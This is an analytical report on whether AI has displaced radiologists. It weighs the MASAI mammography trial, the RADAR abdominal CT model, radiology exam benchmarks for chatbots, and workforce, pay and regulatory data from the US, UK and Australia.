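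The team set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and narrowly did so. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the raw counts, 82 with AI and 93 without, as fewer missed cancers, which is true of the women in the trial but may not be true in general.

Other results were clearer. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% less screen reading.

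The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, though. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer years early can save a life, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused trouble. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

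MASAI is the kind of trial Oakden-Rayner called for in the thesis, and this time the software performed well in clinical use. But a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial tested assistive AI. It shows that one radiologist with software can usually do the work of two, but not how well the software would do alone. The evidence that AI helps radiologists read other scans is less rigorous. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), for example, reports that radiologists detected brain aneurysms better when they used an algorithm alongside their own reading.

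### Specialised models in 2026

The strongest direct comparison between AI and radiologists is for CT scans of the abdomen. *RADAR* describes a model trained on more than 400,000 scans to recognise 146 findings in 18 parts of the body. It learned from radiologists' reports, without manual labelling. Reports had also been the source of the labels in ChestX-ray14, where they caused so much trouble. The model's developers, at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou, dealt with part of the problem by splitting each scan into organs and matching each organ to the sentences about it. They got the idea from watching radiologists, who go through an abdomen organ by organ.

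The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports the results, which appeared in *Science* on 18 September 2026, in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). The model performed almost as well at eight other hospitals, where the average area under the curve was about 0.895, as at its developers' own hospital, where it was 0.913. In two groups of patients whose diagnoses had been established by laboratory analysis of tissue, it scored between 0.891 and 0.984 on four cancers, which rules out that it was only repeating radiologists' opinions. It was more accurate on average than 23 of the 26 radiologists, from 14 hospitals, against whom it was tested. When the radiologists used it, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%.

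An average over 146 findings can hide weak results in a subgroup, and *RADAR* has not been through a trial like MASAI. But it covers far more of a radiologist's work than the networks of 2016 did. A doctor who orders an abdominal CT wants to know about anything that might be wrong, and the model looks for most of the common possibilities at once.

Other specialised models are doing well too. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.89 for prostate cancer at outside hospitals. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, which was trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies. It can write full reports, compare a patient's scans over time and answer questions about them. It beat both general-purpose and medical models, but that doesn't show how it compares with radiologists.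 The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, published by the model's developer, says the model was the only one evaluated that reached the passing standard in a simulation of the British radiology fellowship exam.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose chatbots started much further behind and have improved very fast. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested them on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, only 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model.

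The second version of the exam, from 2026, has 200 cases and also asks the model how confident it is. A correct answer with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that gets 100 cases right and 100 wrong, all with high confidence, therefore scores zero. If it had answered "I don't know" on the 100 it got wrong, it would have scored 1,000 of the 2,000 points.

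The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The best model was nearly level with the radiologists on accuracy alone, so most of the gap came from wrong answers given with high confidence. The models date from before the autumn of 2026, so these scores probably understate what the newest ones can do.

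### What the results support

Hinton's five-year forecast for reading scans was wrong. The *RADAR* results came out about five weeks before his outer limit of ten years. They support the ten-year forecast for abdominal CT, at least when AI is compared with most radiologists on past scans. Comparable results don't exist for every kind of scan radiologists read, and general-purpose models still trailed radiologists on hard cases when confidence was taken into account.

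Oakden-Rayner claimed that a machine had beaten doctors at one real task. That claim looks modest now that a single model can beat most radiologists across 146 findings. His later warnings still apply to that model, because only a trial can show whether patients do better when doctors use it.

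## What happened to radiologists' jobs

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, the number of radiologists kept growing after Hinton advised people to stop training them. The three countries count radiologists differently and over different years:

| Country | Group | Start | End | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | 0.9% |
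| United Kingdom | consultants, full-time equivalent | about 3,630 (2020) | 4,396 (2025) | 3.9% |
| Australia | radiologists, headcount | 2,260 (2019) | 2,652 (2023) | 4.1% |

The American figures come from a Yale team, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every department replied. The 2020 British total is calculated from the census's 2025 total and growth rate. The Australian figures come from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radiology Supply and Demand Compendium Report* (2026).

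The number of radiologists in the United States grew only slightly faster than the population, from 11.1 per 100,000 people to 11.5. The American College of Radiology, by contrast, puts growth at 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, about twice the annual rate in the first count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, but the survey behind the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms. In Australia, average working hours fell slightly, so the full-time equivalent workforce grew by 3.4% a year, compared with 4.1% for the headcount.

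The growth of the Mayo Clinic's radiology department, which news stories often cite, is weak evidence about the profession because it reflects only one employer. The American College of Radiology found that the number of practices with radiologists fell by 14.7% between 2014 and 2023, as large practices absorbed small ones. The average number of radiologists per practice rose by 85%, from 9.7 to 17.9, so a typical surviving employer would have grown much faster than the profession.

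Some stories also confuse radiologists with radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners but don't interpret the images. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, starts with Hinton's forecast and then describes a shortage of 600 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, all of them technologists. Vacancy rates of 15% to 20% are usually for technologists too. AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* reports that the rate for CT technologists rose from 17.7% in 2023 to 19.4% in 2025.

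### Training posts, shortages and pay

American radiology residencies offered 1,090 positions in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025, a rise of 33%. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa gives a lower figure of 1,208 for 2025, which was still a record. The two counts presumably include different programmes. In the UK, the number of trainees grew by 5% a year between 2020 and 2025, to 2,137.

Even if the forecasts deterred some trainees, few training posts went unfilled. British radiology has filled at least 99% of its first-year posts every year since 2013, while the number of applicants per post rose from about 4 to 11. The American College of Radiology's *When the Price of Labor and the Product Diverge* describes fill rates as "robust", though it notes that the applicant pool has softened in recent years. The forecasts may well have put off individual students, like those who told the New Republic's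 resident that they had chosen other careers. But when applicants outnumber posts, many can choose other careers without reducing the number of radiologists trained.

The number of training posts depends largely on money. English hospitals must pay half the cost of each post, and some turn posts down. Lack of money also limits the hiring of qualified radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has 2,313 fewer full-time consultants than safe care requires, a shortfall of 32%, though this is not a count of advertised jobs. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share in 2024. One radiologist who passed the final exams in March 2025 didn't find a job until December because hospitals kept cancelling positions for lack of funding.

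Australia's estimated gap is much smaller, at 1.9% in 2025, partly because the government's model assumes supply matched demand in 2023. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing variously gives the gap for 2038 as 5.4% and 8.0%. Its figures for the shortfall (292.8) and supply (3,674) give 8.0%. For the United States, Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey* reports that 69% of radiologists surveyed in 2023 thought their organisation was understaffed.

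American radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, according to Mousa, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real increase was about a tenth. Mousa also ranks radiology as the second-highest-paid medical specialty, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' two highest-paid occupations in May 2025 were paediatric surgeons, at $502,050, and cardiologists, at $454,940, so its average for radiologists must be lower. Wagedex's *Career Outlook*, which repackages the Bureau's data, gives a median of about $421,000 for radiologists. The Bureau leaves out partners and overtime pay, which may explain much of the difference from Mousa's figure.

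### The arithmetic of jobs

Whether AI reduces the number of radiologists depends on two quantities:

Radiologists needed = scans ÷ scans read per radiologist

Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists who each read 10,000 scans a year, or 10 million in total. AI then lets each of them read 12,000, or 20% more. If the number of scans stayed the same, about 833 radiologists could do the work. But if it rose by 50%, to 15 million, the country would need 1,250.

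Now suppose that AI raises output by 60%, to 16,000 scans per radiologist, and the number of scans increases by only 20%, to 12 million. The country then needs 750 radiologists, a quarter fewer than before. The number needed can rise or fall when reading gets faster, depending on whether scans grow faster than output per radiologist.

In the UK, the number of complex scans, mostly CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of consultants grew by 3.9% a year. Over five years, that is 33% more scans and 21% more consultants, or about 10% more scans per consultant. That 10% should not be credited to AI, because the number of temporary consultants grew by 13.1% a year, trainees read some of the scans, and hospitals now send about 28% of CT scans to outside companies. In 2024/25, more than a million scans also missed the 28-day target for a report.

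The British shortfall would also reduce any job losses. If the UK has 68% of the radiologists it needs, output per radiologist could rise by 47% (1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47) before the UK had more radiologists than its current workload requires. This assumes the College's estimate of need is right, and the College campaigns for more radiologists.

In Australia, Medicare-funded imaging services rose from 21.3 million in 2012–13 to 29.7 million in 2022–23, or 3.4% a year. The number of full-time-equivalent radiologists grew at the same rate between 2019 and 2023. These figures don't show demand growing faster than staff, but the service total counts a quick X-ray the same as a CT scan with hundreds of slices, so it probably understates the growth in work.

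### The projection to 2055

The American College of Radiology's much-quoted projection of radiologist numbers has several versions. Christensen, Parikh and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* that the number of radiologists would grow by 25.7% from 2023 to 2055 if training posts stayed at their 2024 level, and by 40.3% if posts kept growing. The College has since used a figure of 20.9%, which assumes that posts don't grow and radiologists keep leaving at the post-pandemic rate. The 25.7% figure appears to blend exit rates from before and after the pandemic, so the two figures are compatible.

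The companion study, *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Drake and colleagues, 2025), projected that the number of scans would grow by 16.9% to 26.9% over the same period, depending on the type of scan. Headlines about a shortage lasting until 2055 come from combining the two studies. If supply and demand grow by about the same amount, today's shortage neither ends nor gets much worse.

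But scans are projected to grow by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year. If AI raised output per radiologist by 1% a year, that output would be 37% higher by 2055, and the country could keep the 2023 balance between staff and scans with 8% to 15% fewer radiologists. The main projection assumes that people of a given age, sex and insurance type will have as many scans per person as now. If recent trends continue to 2030 instead, the range widens to between 5.6% fewer scans and 45.2% more. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reports that some radiologists doubt the projections, which seems reasonable for a 30-year forecast.

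### Does reading take up only 36% of the day?

A popular explanation for the growth in jobs is that radiologists spend most of their time on work other than reading scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time on direct image interpretation. Langlotz's higher figure of 66.7%, which also counts procedures, appears to be based on this study and one other.

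One of Mousa's readers objected that hospital staff in 2012 are a poor sample of today's radiologists, many of whom work from home and rarely speak to a patient or another doctor. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) partly supports this, reporting that 73% of American radiologists do at least some reading remotely. The best recent figure for the share of time radiologists spend reading images is probably the Royal College of Radiologists' 48%, an average for British consultants that includes reading alongside trainees. These consultants spend another 16% of their time on meetings where specialists discuss patients.

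The number of jobs AI could threaten depends heavily on which figure is used. The table shows how much output per radiologist would rise if AI cut reading time by 30%, roughly the saving in the *RADAR* test, and if it eliminated reading time entirely. It assumes all other work grows in step with the number of scans.

| Share of time spent reading | Reading takes 30% less time | Reading takes no time |
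|---|---|---|
| 36% | +12% | +56% |
| 48% | +17% | +92% |
| 67% | +25% | +200% |

Even if reading scans takes only 36% of radiologists' time, eliminating it would let two radiologists do the work of three. Their other work would therefore limit the damage to employment but not prevent it, and some of that work could be automated too. Software can already draft reports, and choosing scan settings doesn't look especially hard to automate.

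### Why AI hasn't reduced the workload

So far, AI has saved British radiologists very little time. Three-quarters of the UK's radiology departments use it in some form, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it to interpret images, 13% say it has reduced their workload, 15% say it has increased it, and the rest have noticed no change. Tools that draft reports did best. Only 11% of departments use them, but 24% of those say the tools have reduced their workload. These figures are department heads' impressions over a single year, and some of the tools were new.

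Most tools look for one finding on one type of scan, so a radiologist still has to read the rest of the scan. Mousa estimates that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of American scans. Checking the software also takes time. One British radiologist told the College that AI slows stroke reporting because it is often wrong and the radiologist then has to explain the disagreement in the report.

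If reading scans hasn't become much cheaper, AI can't have raised demand much by making it cheaper. That is a problem for the optimistic account of the past decade in Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), which attributes the growth in the number of American radiologists to AI making them more effective and therefore more in demand.

A better example of that effect predates deep learning. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Faster results made scans more useful, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Scanning also improved in other ways during this period, so the switch to digital images doesn't explain all of the increase.

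More recent growth has other causes. In England, the number of CT scans ordered by emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, although visits per person stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists suspects that doctors sometimes order a scan when an examination or a senior colleague's opinion would be enough. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* points to similar causes in the United States, including scans that doctors order to protect themselves from lawsuits. Ageing populations and new screening programmes also increase demand. Rising demand and small time savings are together enough to explain why employment grew.

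### Regulation, liability and billing

American rules also make it hard to remove the radiologist. The Food and Drug Administration clears assistive AI if its maker shows that it matches a product already on the market. Makers of autonomous AI must also show that their software will reject scans it can't handle. IDx-DR, an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor.

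A hospital with permission to use autonomous AI may still be unable to insure it. Many malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one insurer offers an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that a single software fault could harm many patients at once. IDx-DR's maker gets around this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if the clinics follow the instructions.

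Payment is the other obstacle. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* examined ten AI products and found that only one had a billing code, and providers could use that code only in combination with human work. The sample is small, and a chatbot chose the products. But the older mammography software shows how much payment matters. In 2001 Medicare began covering the software, paying radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, even though it brought no clinical benefit.

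These rules will probably affect radiologists' jobs more in the next ten years than they did in the last ten. In 2016 no software could have read most scans alone, even if the law had allowed it. A model like *RADAR* makes it more plausible that radiologists keep some of their work because of the law rather than the limits of the technology.

### Hospital executives who want to replace radiologists

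Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulators. He proposed having AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. The head of a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare called the idea "a game-changer".

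A third executive, David Lubarsky of Westchester Medical Center, said his system's AI is wrong in only 3 of every 10,000 negative results for women not at high risk. In the MASAI trial, about 15 in every 10,000 women screened with AI had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, even though radiologists read every mammogram. The populations differ, but Lubarsky's figure is low enough that it may reflect short follow-up.

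Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, replied that AI-only reading would "immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, who runs radiology for Los Angeles County's public hospitals, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both sides have a financial interest, since Katz pays radiologists and Suhail is one. The employment figures can't show who is right, because Katz's claim is about what AI could do if the rules changed.

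Katz's specific proposal would do the work of fewer radiologists than "a great deal" suggests. Suppose screening mammograms take up 10% of a department's radiologist hours and AI clears nine out of ten. The department would need 9% fewer hours. If its scans increased as fast as complex scans have in the UK, the extra work would offset that reduction in under two years. To replace a great deal of radiologists, AI would also have to read CT and MRI scans without a radiologist.

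### Radiology and other jobs

Mousa expects many skilled jobs to follow radiology's path, because they also combine varied tasks, high stakes and demand that grows when prices fall. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* disagrees, because few other workers have as much legal protection. Patients couldn't legally use any of the ten products in its sample without a professional, and a hospital that replaced its radiologists would risk being sued, while a software developer's customers face no such restrictions.

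The same essay points out that headcount is a poor test of whether AI has reduced demand for radiologists. Training posts limit the supply, so when demand falls, pay should fall before the number of radiologists does. The table at the start of this section is therefore weak evidence about demand. But American radiologists' pay rose faster than prices between 2015 and 2025, so the essay's own test doesn't show a fall in demand either.

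The objection about legal protection is stronger. Radiology shows that a profession can grow alongside accurate software when the law requires a doctor and the software saves little time. Neither condition holds in content moderation, where Mousa reports that machines already make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.
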